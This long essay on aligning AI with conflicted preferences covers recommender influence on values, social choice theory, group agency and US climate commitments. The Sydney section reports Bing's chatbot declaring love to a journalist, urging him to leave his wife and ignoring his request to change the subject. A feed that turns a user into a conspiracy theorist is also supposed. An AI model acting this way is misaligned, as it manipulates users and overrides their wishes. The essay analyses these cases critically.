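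Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on what the description leaves out. If Diana bought the trainer herself and told it to ignore her excuses, she has something like a self-binding directive, while Bob never asked for one. Exercise also doesn't work by giving her false beliefs. A designer could add such facts to the description, but someone would first have to decide which facts make an influence legitimate. The problem therefore resembles the one Armstrong and Mindermann found for the smoker, except that here the observer already knows every reward function and still cannot say which to serve.

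### Proposals to govern the change

If a system cannot avoid influencing people, its designers might try to regulate that influence. Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which the thing to be controlled is how a person's preferences change over time. They want this change to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, free from manipulation and "epistemically grounded", which presumably means that it responds to evidence. They also want it to leave the person empowered when the future is uncertain.

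These conditions distinguish Bob's case from Diana's better than the rewards do. Bob endorses what the feed did after it has influenced him, so endorsement alone would excuse the feed. The evidence requirement would not, assuming the theories are false. Diana's trainer seems to meet that requirement, though repeated nudging might still amount to manipulation.

Measuring whether a system meets the conditions would be harder. Kanwal and Tran themselves review evidence that asking people about their preferences helps form them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as survival rates than when she gives the equivalent death rates, and the order of survey questions affects the answers. A company that asks users whether they endorse how its product has changed them is likely to influence the reply. The conditions could also conflict. Someone who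 reads widely and honestly about religion may end up less coherent than she began, and an assistant that put coherence first would have to discourage her from reading.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues discuss more modest measures: requiring apps to include time limits, restricting potentially addictive design features, and setting age limits. These measures don't require anyone to trace how a user's values develop, and time limits let her decide how much is too much. But they can't do much about influence that takes no extra time, since a feed could make Bob a conspiracy theorist in twenty minutes a day.

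### What the reporter wanted from Sydney

A chatbot can influence a user more directly than a feed, because it answers her. In a famous early case from February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked for about two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney. Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that she hides. Sydney later said that it loved him, that he was unhappily married, and that he should leave his wife. He said he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but it kept returning to his marriage.

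It is hard to say what Roose wanted. He had asked for dark fantasies, so he had invited some of the strangeness. As a journalist testing a new product, he was looking for its limits, and he came away with a story that people still discuss. He also stayed for two hours, which a company measuring engagement would count as a success. But nothing suggests that he wanted a machine's help in ending his marriage. He plainly asked Sydney to talk about something else, and that request, which Sydney ignored, is the best guide to what he wanted at that point.

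Microsoft's aims conflicted too. It wanted to attract people to a search engine that had far fewer users than Google, and a chatbot with a personality drew a lot of attention. It also wanted a dependable search assistant. It had opened the product to early testers partly to learn how it would fail, but it presumably didn't want this failure to become front-page news. Within days, it limited conversations to five turns. This settled Microsoft's conflict by making such episodes less likely, but it also ended harmless long conversations, which made the product somewhat worse for users who had no such conflict.

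### Developers' rules about reliance

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, covers cases where a user's impulses and interests diverge. Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the user. When someone relies on Claude, Claude should consider whether they would endorse this "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can rely on Claude for it without losing anything. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is.

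OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which directs the assistant to support people's connections with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Sydney's advice to Roose would clearly break this rule.

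Both documents reject the idea that a user who keeps talking must be getting what she wants. Anthropic's test goes further by targeting an idealised form of the user's endorsed values. This raises the difficulties with Huck's reflection again, on a small scale. Someone who talks to an assistant every night because she is lonely might be glad of the company after an hour's thought, but regret it after a month of better friendships. The assistant has to guess which reflection counts, and it works for a company that may earn more if she stays. A published rule at least lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promise.

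The obvious objection is paternalism, meaning interference with someone's choices for her own good. An assistant that ended the conversation at midnight because its user would be tired in the morning would be treating her like a child. In the phone experiment, about four in ten participants wanted no change in how much they used their phones, and for about one in five the estimated problem was under ten minutes a day. A uniform limit would restrict all these people to help the 13 per cent who lost more than 100 minutes.

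The same experiment suggests letting people set their own limits. Most of those who could did so, and use fell by 16 per cent without anyone overruling them. An assistant could likewise ask a user early in the evening when she wants to stop, and remind her at that time. If she then says she wants to continue, a reminder leaves her free to do so, whereas a lock she set herself holds her to her earlier decision. Neither method requires a theory of her true self, though a lock favours her earlier choice, as the deposit contract did for smokers.

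Letting users set their own limits works less well for people who don't know they have a problem. It doesn't help a user like Bob at all, because the system has already altered his standards and he would set no limit on conspiracy theories. In such cases the designer must either accept the user's present preferences or rely on a standard that doesn't come from them.

### Norms for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, prefer such a standard from the start. They reject the view that aligning a system with someone means matching her preferences, partly because preferences leave out much of what people value. They argue that a system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should help negotiate the norms. Micah Carroll, who led the work on changing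 reward functions, co-wrote the paper.

People already depend on norms of this kind. A good bartender stops serving a customer who is very drunk, without first working out whether the customer's evening self or morning self is the real one. The norm exists because many people, including those who have to share the road with the customer afterwards, have thought about what bars are for. Similarly, a search assistant like Sydney shouldn't declare love to its users or advise them to divorce, however curious or uncomfortable the user in this case was.

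The approach also explains the oddity in the improved Twitter feed, which broke ties against hostility even though this did not follow from any reader's stated preferences. Doing so would be a sensible norm for a company that arranges what millions of people read about each other. Readers could accept it for the same reason they accept an editor's rule against abuse on a letters page.

Even with norms, however, an assistant still has to understand individual users. Its role, like that of a doctor or a financial adviser, surely includes serving the client's interests, so Diana's assistant has to decide whether it is in her interest to stay on the couch or go to the gym. A role can narrow the question, for instance by ruling out deception or by requiring the assistant to ask Diana before it starts to nudge her, but her answer may still depend on when it asks.

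Roles for new kinds of product are also unsettled, and people can attach bad norms to a role. In Huck's town, respectable people thought that being a good neighbour included returning a runaway slave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reply that the enslaved people had a stake in that norm but no part in making it, which is a good reason to insist on negotiation among everyone affected. Companion chatbots are a harder case for them. Some customers pay for declarations of love like the ones that disturbed Roose, so the norms of a search assistant do not apply. The people negotiating the new norms would include users who want the chatbot at midnight and wish in the morning that they had gone to bed.

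## A workers' vote whose majorities contradict each other

People who negotiate norms together have to turn their separate views into one decision, and this can go wrong even when each of them is perfectly consistent. Imagine three workers who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable, and otherwise to keep the rise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, suppose that after a full discussion the workers hold these views:

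| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker reasons correctly. Worker 1, for example, sees no point in paying for the guard because she thinks it wouldn't work. But a different pair of workers supports each premise, and nobody supports all three.

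Under the conclusion-based procedure, the workers vote directly on the sacrifice and unanimously keep the rise, so the company rejects a proposal after accepting every premise that supports it. Under the premise-based procedure, the workers vote only on the three premises, and the decision follows logically from the results. The company then gives up the rise, although all its owners oppose this. An assistant that runs the payroll would have to know which procedure determines the company's decision.

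Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the problem in courts. Suppose three judges must hold a defendant liable if, and only if, he had a valid contract and broke it. Two judges think there was a valid contract and two think he broke it, but only one thinks both. The judges will therefore find him not liable if they vote directly on liability, but liable if they vote on each issue separately. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit renames it the discursive dilemma in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), because any group that decides on the basis of reasons can face it, and because it is a hard choice rather than a strict paradox.

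In another of Pettit's examples, the conflict is reversed. The workers will introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One worker accepts only the first reason, one accepts only the second, and one accepts neither. So a majority wants the clock even though a majority rejects each reason for it.

The workers could also resolve the contradiction by keeping their unanimous conclusion and dropping a premise. They might decide, for example, that the danger can't be serious after all. But they can't use the vote counts to choose which premise to drop, since each passed by two votes to one.

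### What no voting procedure can do

List and Pettit prove that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They ask for an aggregation procedure that turns the members' judgements into collective judgements and meets three conditions:

- it works for every combination of views the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are rational;
- it treats all members alike, so that it makes no difference who holds which view;
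- it treats all propositions alike, so that the collective judgement on each one depends only on which members accept it, and depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

They also want the collective judgements to be as rational as the members' own. The group must accept either a proposition or its negation, but never both, and must accept whatever follows from what it accepts. The theorem is that no procedure can meet all these conditions once the group has to judge two independent propositions and whether both are true.

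A simpler version of the workers' vote, from Pettit's 2001 paper, shows why. It leaves out the question of bearable loss, so worker 3, who thinks the danger serious and the guard effective, now favours giving up the rise, while the other two still oppose it. Three propositions then have exactly two supporters each: that the danger is serious, that the guard is effective, and that the workers should keep the rise. A procedure that treats members and propositions alike must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the result is inconsistent, because the first two imply giving up the rise. If it accepts none, it must accept that the workers should give up the rise, since it has to accept either that they should keep it or that they should give it up. But giving it up implies that the danger is serious, which the procedure has not accepted.

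The same argument works for any larger odd number of workers. For an even number, a half-and-half split over the sacrifice is enough, because the procedure would then have to treat both sides alike.

A group that wants consistent judgements therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit discuss the options. It could give one member the final say, perhaps only when the votes conflict and with a right of appeal. It could settle some questions first and let the answers determine the others, as the premise-based procedure does. That works if the members agree on which questions come first, but one member may treat as a conclusion what another treats as a premise. Someone who is sure the company can't afford the guard may start from that belief and come to doubt the danger.

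The group could also accept only propositions with very large majorities. If it votes on *k* questions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees that its judgements never conflict. With four questions the threshold is three-quarters, so three workers would have to agree unanimously. They would keep the rise and have no collective view about the danger, the guard or the loss. List and Pettit think most groups with such a rule would get very little done.

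The most attractive option is for members' views to become more alike, though they need not fully agree. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting gives consistent judgements if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. The three workers can't be lined up this way. Each is the only one to reject a particular premise, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, and it has only two. If worker 2 persuades worker 1 that the danger is slight, the three can stand in the order 1, 2, 3, and the majority agrees with worker 2, in the middle, on every question. The workers still disagree about the guard and the loss, but their collective judgements are consistent.

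### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's paradox, an older result, shows that a group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member has a consistent ranking. Three friends are choosing a holiday. The first prefers Lisbon to Oslo and Oslo to Vienna, the second prefers Oslo to Vienna and Vienna to Lisbon, and the third prefers Vienna to Lisbon and Lisbon to Oslo. Two of the three prefer Lisbon to Oslo, two prefer Oslo to Vienna, and two prefer Vienna to Lisbon, so together they have the same cyclic preferences as the traveller who lost her money swapping tickets.

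The workers' contradictory majorities illustrate a general result that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. When a group must rank at least three options, no procedure can always produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting four conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. It also must not let one person's preferences always decide the outcome.

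List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, compare their theorem with Arrow's. One can treat a ranking as a set of judgements, such as "Lisbon is better than Oslo", together with the rule that if Lisbon beats Oslo and Oslo beats Vienna, Lisbon beats Vienna. The friends' cycle then becomes a discursive dilemma, because majorities accept that Lisbon beats Oslo and that Oslo beats Vienna, but reject that Lisbon beats Vienna. But neither theorem simply follows from the other. List and Pettit require that all members be treated equally, which is stronger than Arrow's requirement that there be no dictator, and that all propositions be treated alike, which is stronger than his condition on pairs. However, they don't need his assumption that the group respects unanimous preferences.

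Arrow's theorem does not rule out procedures that compare two options by also using how people rank the other options. In the Borda count, each friend gives two points to her favourite city, one to the next and none to the last. Every city gets three points, so the result is a tie, which is consistent. But adding or removing a city can change how the others rank. Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel, although a procedure that used strength of feeling would need the common scale that nobody could supply for Bob's two selves.

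The theorem about judgements leaves open which propositions a group should settle first. Neither theorem shows how often the majorities in real groups contradict each other, and both allow majority voting when members' views fit certain patterns. The theorems show that a group's will depends partly on its procedure, and that an assistant can't recover it from the members' opinions alone. They don't show that the group has no will for the assistant to serve.

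### Groups that can act against their own judgement

Even a group that never votes on premises and conclusions together will face the dilemma over time. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to increase defence spending, both by majority vote. In September it must decide whether to increase other spending. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for the rest, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. Each member's budget is workable, but a majority would vote for the increase in September, committing the party to spend more on everything without raising taxes.

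Pettit thinks a party can't let its majorities contradict each other. Its members share a purpose, and they can't advance it by acting on conflicting judgements. The party would also lose its supporters and become a laughing stock if it tolerated contradictions, or if it escaped every one by abandoning an earlier promise. It is therefore under great pressure to let past decisions limit new ones, even when most members would now vote otherwise. He calls a group that does this an integration of people, and contrasts it with an aggregation, such as the general public. A poll may find that the public wants lower taxes and higher spending on everything, but nobody can fairly accuse the public of contradicting itself, because it never undertook to be consistent.

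An integrated group can hold a judgement that none of its members holds. If the workers use the premise-based procedure, their chair can announce, "our intention is fixed", when no worker intends to give up the rise. Pettit insists that this isn't mysterious, because the members' views and their willingness to follow the procedure fully determine what the group thinks. But since the group's judgements can differ from those of every member, he regards it as an agent in its own right. He also calls it a person, because others can hold it to what it has said.

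In *Akrasia, Collective and Individual* (2003), he applies this to weakness of will. He calls an agent akratic if its own attitudes require a response that it fails to give under normal conditions. The attitudes can be intentions as well as judgements, so the definition covers some of the broken resolutions that Holton distinguishes from akrasia. It excludes failures caused by compulsions that the agent can't get rid of, so it probably excludes Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

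Pettit argues that mere collections of people and aggregations cannot be akratic, but integrated groups can. Suppose the workers' company has resolved, by the premise-based procedure, to buy the guard. When the money is due, the chair calls a simple vote, and all three workers vote to pay themselves the rise. No worker has been weak-willed, since each opposed the sacrifice all along. But the company has acted against a judgement that it reached by its own rules and never withdrew. If the workers had never adopted a procedure for holding themselves to earlier decisions, the company would have had no judgement to violate. Hernandez Flowerman, writing about political will, starts from a similar distinction to work out which political bodies count as agents.

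Pettit uses Plato's comparison between the constitution of a city and that of a soul to draw a lesson about individuals. He describes akrasia as "a sort of constitutional disorder", in which an agent fails to achieve the unity it claims when it speaks for itself. When the teacher on her couch declares that it is time to grade papers, she presents herself as someone who will act on that judgement, rather than just reporting one of her desires, but then she doesn't act on it. Frankfurt's wanton, who has no preference about which of his desires wins, is more like the public in an opinion poll, because he makes no such claim and so doesn't fall short of it.

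This gives a reason to take the teacher's announcement seriously without ranking her desires. She has invited other people to rely on what she said, and an assistant might do so. But Pettit's account doesn't determine which of an agent's conflicting commitments is mistaken. Just as the workers could drop a premise instead of giving up their pay rise, Huck could restore his unity either by betraying Jim or by abandoning his belief that Miss Watson owns Jim. On this view, akrasia is a sign that an agent has something to repair, but an assistant that always enforced the announced judgement would sometimes correct the wrong commitment.

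### Objections to group agents

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is only an indirect way of describing its members. On his view, "the working class is determined to resist a law" means that all or most workers are determined to resist it. Pettit replies that this can't explain the workers' company, which judges that the sacrifice is worthwhile although none of its members does. A follower of Quinton might answer that the company judges nothing, and that its owners are obeying a rule whose result they dislike, as they might obey a coin toss. But unlike a coin toss, each of the company's decisions has to fit the one before. The procedure responds to reasons over time, which is much of what we look for when we credit a person with judgements.

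In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Leo Townsend (2013) thinks the theory has trouble explaining how such a group could come into existence. He imagines a television station asking three viewers about replacing one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Most want a programme replaced, but most want to keep the first programme and most want to keep the second. The station may find these results hard to act on, but they show a disagreement among the viewers rather than a contradiction, because each majority consists of different people. Contradictions matter only for something that is already a single agent, so it would be circular to explain how a group becomes an agent by saying that it has to avoid them.

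Pettit can escape part of this objection. Unlike the viewers, the workers share a purpose, since each intends that they run the company together and knows that the others do too. The company will fail if their joint decisions conflict, so even before any group agent exists, each worker has a personal reason to want consistent decisions. Townsend accepts that this explains the pressure on the group to be consistent. The three viewers would feel the same pressure if they bought the station together.

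He objects more seriously to the next step. Adopting a procedure for collective reasoning looks like something the group does, but a group can't act until it is an agent. He tentatively suggests that a group becomes a person partly because other people treat it as one. That seems right about companies, which depend on courts and customers to hold them to their word. But the objection may demand too much of the first step. As Pettit notes, the members of a group can't vote on every procedure they use, because they would need a procedure for that vote, and so on without end. Some procedures must become established because everyone goes along with them. Three workers who get used to letting the chair read out what follows from earlier votes have begun to reason collectively, even if the company never decided to do so.

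*Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* rejects the theorems' assumption that what a group should believe depends on its members' beliefs. It argues that this depends on the group's evidence instead. The group then doesn't need to combine opinions, so the impossibility results are not a problem for it. This is plainly good advice for some of the workers' questions. Whether the danger is serious depends on the wiring, so an assistant that had read the inspection reports would help more by sharing them than by counting votes. The advice is less helpful about the loss of pay, because what the workers can bear depends partly on what they care about, and it would be hard to call the group theirs if it decided this without consulting them.

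Pettit admits that the company is also a very limited kind of person. It has no feelings or perceptions, forms views only on matters related to its purpose, and reasons slowly, one step at a time. He calls such persons "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". An assistant can treat the company's commitments as its alignment target without supposing that the company would suffer if they were broken. The assistant may also find the company easier to consult than a divided individual. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group agent needs an authorised spokesperson or a constructed voice, and it must be able to make and honour commitments. The teacher, by contrast, uses the same voice to announce that she will work and to explain why she hasn't started.

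### Whether a person is a committee

If a group can be akratic like a person, perhaps a conflicted person is enough like a group for an assistant to treat her as a committee. The toy model of parts suggests this, and so does the common way of saying that part of someone wants to leave and part of her wants to stay.

The comparison works best for decisions spread over time. Suppose a woman decides in January to save for a house, in March to take a job she loves that pays less, and in June to take her family on an expensive holiday. Each choice made sense to her in her mood at the time, but she can't afford all three. She has the same problem as the political party and can solve it in the same ways. She can let her earlier decisions determine whether she takes the holiday, or she can openly revise one of them. An assistant that manages her money could show her the conflict in June and ask which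 she prefers, without knowing how many parts she has.

*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* develops the related idea that someone may control herself better by asking what she should do as a person who lasts over time, instead of what she should do at this moment. It also describes Aristotle's account of the akratic, who fails to use knowledge that would stop him. He knows a general rule against what he is about to do, and in a sense he knows that the rule covers the thing in front of him, but he doesn't have that second fact in mind. The equivalent in a committee would be a premise that all the members accept but nobody puts to the vote. An assistant could help with this kind of failure by mentioning the fact. Michael Bratman's Sam already knows what he is drinking and what it will do to him, so he needs a different kind of help.

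The comparison fails when an assistant tries to count votes. A committee has a definite number of members, who have equal votes because each is a person with an equal claim, but a person's parts have no definite number. If the smoker has one part that wants cigarettes and one that wants health, the vote is tied. If we divide the wish for health into a wish to live long and a wish to breathe easily, she votes to quit by two to one. We could just as well divide the craving into a taste for nicotine and a need for company. The condition that a procedure treat all members alike is compelling for the workers but has no clear meaning for a person's parts.

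A person's parts may not have complete and consistent views either. Each worker has an opinion on every question, but a craving doesn't include an opinion about whether cigarettes cause cancer. Sebo avoids this difficulty by treating whole standpoints as the parts, such as a woman's outlook at work and her outlook at home. A standpoint can include judgements on many subjects, so it is more like a voter than an urge is. But the woman's two standpoints share a memory and a capacity for reasoning, and she can usually move from one to the other by thinking about it.

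Pettit himself is wary of treating one person as a committee. He considers an executive who wants one thing for himself while his company requires another, and rejects the idea that two persons of equal standing debate the matter within him. Two separate people with conflicting reasons, such as their own careers or loyalties, may run out of arguments and have to compete or toss a coin. Pettit thinks we can't imagine this happening between two persons in one head. In his view, the human being is in charge and decides whether to act for himself or for the company. His argument concerns a person's roles, but it also counts against treating the teacher as a committee of her desires. However divided she is, she is the one who has to get up or stay where she is, and who will answer for the ungraded papers.

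So an assistant may use the comparison to look for conflicts and suggest ways to settle them. It has much less reason to hold a vote among a person's parts and act on the result.

### Bargaining between the parts

Bargaining might seem better than voting because it can account for how much each side cares. The smoker could serve both her wish for company and her wish for health by giving up most cigarettes and keeping the one she shares with a friend on Fridays.

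A bargain between people depends on what each would get if they failed to agree. The workers can leave the company, so the terms they accept will reflect what they could earn elsewhere. The smoker's craving can't leave her, and if the parts of her fail to agree, she presumably goes on smoking fourteen cigarettes a day. Any deal that improves on this for every part must satisfy the craving at least as well as her current smoking does, so the terms favour whichever part is already winning. An assistant could choose a different starting point, such as the life she would lead without cigarettes, but that would favour the other side.

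Differences of belief create another problem, which Andrew Critch's theorem makes precise. Suppose two of the workers ask a machine to manage a safety budget but can't agree on what it should aim for or how likely an electrical alarm is. One puts the chance at 10 per cent in any month, and the other puts it at 50 per cent. They start with equal influence.

Keeping their influence equal whatever happens would not be Pareto-optimal. The worried worker thinks quiet months are less likely than her colleague does, so she would give up influence in those months in exchange for more after alarms. Her colleague would take the other side of that bet. Both expect to gain, so an optimal plan includes the bet. Each worker's influence is then multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened. After one alarm the ratio is 0.5 to 0.1, or five to one in favour of the worried worker. After three alarms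 in a row it is 125 to one, and the machine pursues her aims almost exclusively.

Two adults who agreed to this could hardly complain afterwards, but the result is more troubling inside one person. A woman might dread flying partly because she expects the plane to crash and partly because she hates being far from her children. If one part of her holds both the expectation and the wish to be near them, each safe landing reduces the influence of both. Safe landings should make her less afraid of crashing, but they give her no reason to care less about being near her children.

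Kulveit and Hadshar think this outcome somewhat cruel, and add that a person's complicated values would tend to lose influence to simple ones. If each part has limited capacity, it has to divide that capacity between working out what it values and predicting the world. Parts with simple values have more left for prediction, which would tend to give them more influence. A taste for sugar, for instance, could gain influence at the expense of a wish to be a good parent.

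The part of Huck that grew up among slaveholders is probably good at predicting what armed men on the river will do. Under the theorem, predicting them accurately would give that part more say over whether to betray Jim, even though being able to predict slave-catchers is no evidence that they are right.

The theorem depends on the parties having different beliefs. If both workers expected alarms equally often, every observation would multiply their influence by the same number, so the ratio would never change. An assistant could therefore first help the woman use all her evidence to settle what she believes about flying, and only then weigh her wishes against each other. Doing this for two separate people would mean refusing them a bet they both want. A single person has less to lose, because she presumably wants to know whether the plane is safe and doesn't want her dread to gain or lose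 influence through a bet.

Other ways of organising a bargain have similar weaknesses. Kulveit and Hadshar consider a market in which the parts trade, with computing time as the natural currency. Values that need little computing time could again get the larger share, or complicated values could come under pressure to become simpler. Markets also need rules and regulators to prevent collusion, and a person would have to get these from somewhere. One could give every part more computing power and a carefully designed negotiating procedure, but Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that designing the procedure is "the hard core of the problem, just renamed".

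They find social choice theory, which includes Arrow's theorem, relevant but incomplete. The work they know of usually assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world. They also find too little work on agents with limited reasoning ability or on preferences that change over time. These gaps matter for the smoker, whose wishes may depend on her beliefs about her stress and may be different next year.

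Kulveit therefore wanted a theory of hierarchical agency, which would describe how intentions at different scales interact, from the parts of a person to the people in a company. In 2023 he was working on this research direction, which he described as a personal guess, and had no results to report. The title of a later LessWrong post that refers to his and Hadshar's still calls hierarchical agency "a missing piece in AI alignment". Such a theory would have to explain cases like the workers' company, whose payroll assistant may face a worker who is torn about the rise, a majority that wants to keep it, and a company that has resolved to give it up. Pettit's account explains how the company can have a commitment that its three owners don't share, but not when the assistant should put that commitment ahead of what all three owners want.

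## The United States and its climate commitments

A national government is a group agent like the workers' company, but elections keep changing who runs it. Since 2016 the United States has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, left it, rejoined it and left it again. An AI system that helped the government carry out its climate policy throughout that time would have had to change direction three times.

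### The record since 2016

Countries adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The dates below come mainly from WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories*, a treaty record kept by a United Nations agency, and from a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | The US signs the agreement and pledges to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels |
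| 3 September 2016 | The Obama administration formally accepts it |
| 1 June 2017 | President Trump announces that the US will leave |
| 4 November 2019 | The US gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The withdrawal takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden accepts the agreement again |
| 19 February 2021 | The US is a member again |
| 22 April 2021 | Biden pledges a cut of 50 to 52 per cent by 2030 |
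| 20 January 2025 | Trump, back in office, orders a second withdrawal |
| 27 January 2025 | The US gives formal notice |
| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect |

The Paris Agreement contains a mild commitment device. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and must then wait another year before leaving (United Nations, 2025). Trump's first withdrawal therefore took effect the day after the election he lost, and the US was outside the agreement for 107 days. Biden's return restarted the three-year period, but it ended in February 2024, so only the one-year wait remained when Trump withdrew again in 2025.

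American law does little to hold a president to the Paris Agreement. Obama accepted it without asking for the Senate's consent, and according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a president acting alone can enter or leave such agreements. The parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), had a firmer basis because the Senate approved it unanimously in 1992. Trump decided to leave it too, without consulting the Senate. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision, the US was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and is the only country to have announced that it wants to leave.

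In late 2026 the US is outside the Paris Agreement (UNFCCC, *United States of America*) but still formally belongs to the UN climate convention. The UN received notice of the US withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later (United Nations, 2026). The law professor Jean Galbraith, cited in NRDC's *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements*, thinks a later president could rejoin both without another Senate vote.

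Some American politicians are already promising this. The federal government sent nobody to COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, but a coalition of mostly Democratic governors, mayors and members of Congress brought about 120 delegates. In Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance*, Representative Yassamin Ansari admits that Democrats made a similar promise before Trump won his second term, when they told other countries that his first was "an aberration, that it would not happen again".

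### Where political will breaks down

In a 2019 Pew survey, most Americans said the government was doing too little about climate change, but their support had not produced major legislation. Commentators often blame failures of climate policy on a lack of "political will", usually meaning that too few people want action, but Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, thinks this can't be the whole explanation.

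She defines a political agent as a group with its own decision procedure and an identity that survives changes of membership, such as the Senate or the government as a whole. Its will is the whole system by which it moves itself to act. Pettit and List trace collective akrasia to conflicts between a group's judgements and its members' judgements, but she thinks the system can also fail in other places. Adapting an account of individual akrasia by the philosopher Amélie Rorty, she describes four breaks:

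- failure of commitment, in which the agent has an aim but does not commit itself to achieving it;
- failure of rationality, in which it is committed but misjudges its circumstances or options;
- true akrasia, in which it judges one course best but does not decide to take it;
- failure to follow through, in which it decides but does not carry out the decision.

The aims come from what the agent exists to do. The preamble to the US Constitution lists some of these aims, such as justice and domestic tranquillity. Hernandez Flowerman thinks a government that leaves its citizens exposed to climate change acts against its own best interests.

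She attributes failures of commitment to polarisation. A party that hopes to win the next election has a reason to put off controversial bills and to deny its rivals a success. Each party may reason sensibly, yet the government takes neither party's course, like a person who can't decide between two plans. This describes Congress quite well, and its members also disagreed about the latest withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). But it doesn't describe the Paris record, because presidents could act alone and the country followed each party's course in turn.

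Her main example of a failure of rationality is adaptive preference, thinking less of an option because one can't have it. After the Senate voted down the Green New Deal, an ambitious climate plan, some proposals aimed to keep warming below 2°C or 3°C instead of 1.5°C. But a government that passes the strongest bill it can get may still want a stronger one, as Biden apparently did. Forecasters expected his Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 to bring emissions about 40 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, compared with 30 per cent without it. In November he reaffirmed his pledge to cut them by 50 to 52 per cent, which the law would not achieve.

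A government can also fail in this way by getting the facts wrong. According to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026), Trump's second administration has rolled back the "endangerment finding", in which the Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. If that conclusion was correct, the government has stopped acting on a fact directly relevant to its aims.

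Hernandez Flowerman argues that true akrasia arises from veto points, where a minority can stop a proposal. Under the filibuster, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 senators can block what 59 want. Each state also has two senators regardless of population. She defines the government's judgement as what most policymakers agree on, so when a minority blocks a climate bill that most of them support, the government fails to act on its own judgement.

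The government has probably not made such a judgement. The workers' company used its own procedure to decide to buy the guard, and the owners then ignored that decision. A bill that fails in the Senate, by contrast, has not passed the procedure by which the US government decides, so one could equally say that most of the members thought the bill best but the government never did.

The United States' record on the Paris Agreement is best described as a failure to follow through. Hernandez Flowerman relies on Holton's view that weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of an intention. She considers a revision unreasonable if it prevents the agent from doing what it judges would best achieve its aims. She argues that rolling back climate policy is weak-willed unless the government has found that other policies would serve its aims better.

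During COP31, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the conference and said the Trump administration was focused on expanding "affordable, reliable, secure energy sources". Hernandez Flowerman could answer that this is a bad reason to ignore climate change, and she may well be right. But then her diagnosis of weakness depends on a prior judgement about the national interest. Someone who thought the Paris Agreement harmed the country would say that the US was weak when it rejoined in 2021.

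A dispute over money gives a less partisan example. Congress had authorised a $20 billion fund for nonprofit groups to lend to clean energy projects. Phillis (2026), in *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*, reports that the head of the EPA, Lee Zeldin, froze the money and cancelled the grants, alleging mismanagement and possible fraud. A trial judge ruled against him, saying the agency had not produced evidence of fraud when asked. An appeals panel overturned her ruling, but in August 2026 a divided full appeals court held that the cancellation was improper. It paused its decision for several days so that the agency could ask the Supreme Court to step in.

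If the full court is right, the executive refused to carry out a decision that the government had made under its own rules and had not repealed when Zeldin cancelled the grants. One can call this a failure to follow through whether or not the loans were a good idea.

### Whether the United States is weak-willed

One objection is that Obama's government and Trump's are different agents, so neither revised an intention. Hernandez Flowerman replies that the agent is still the United States, and that an agent can change even large parts of its internal makeup and remain the same agent. International practice supports her, since the notice of the second withdrawal ends the membership that began when Biden accepted the agreement and treats the new administration as bound by the one-year wait. Ansari's humility also makes sense only if the country that broke its word still exists.

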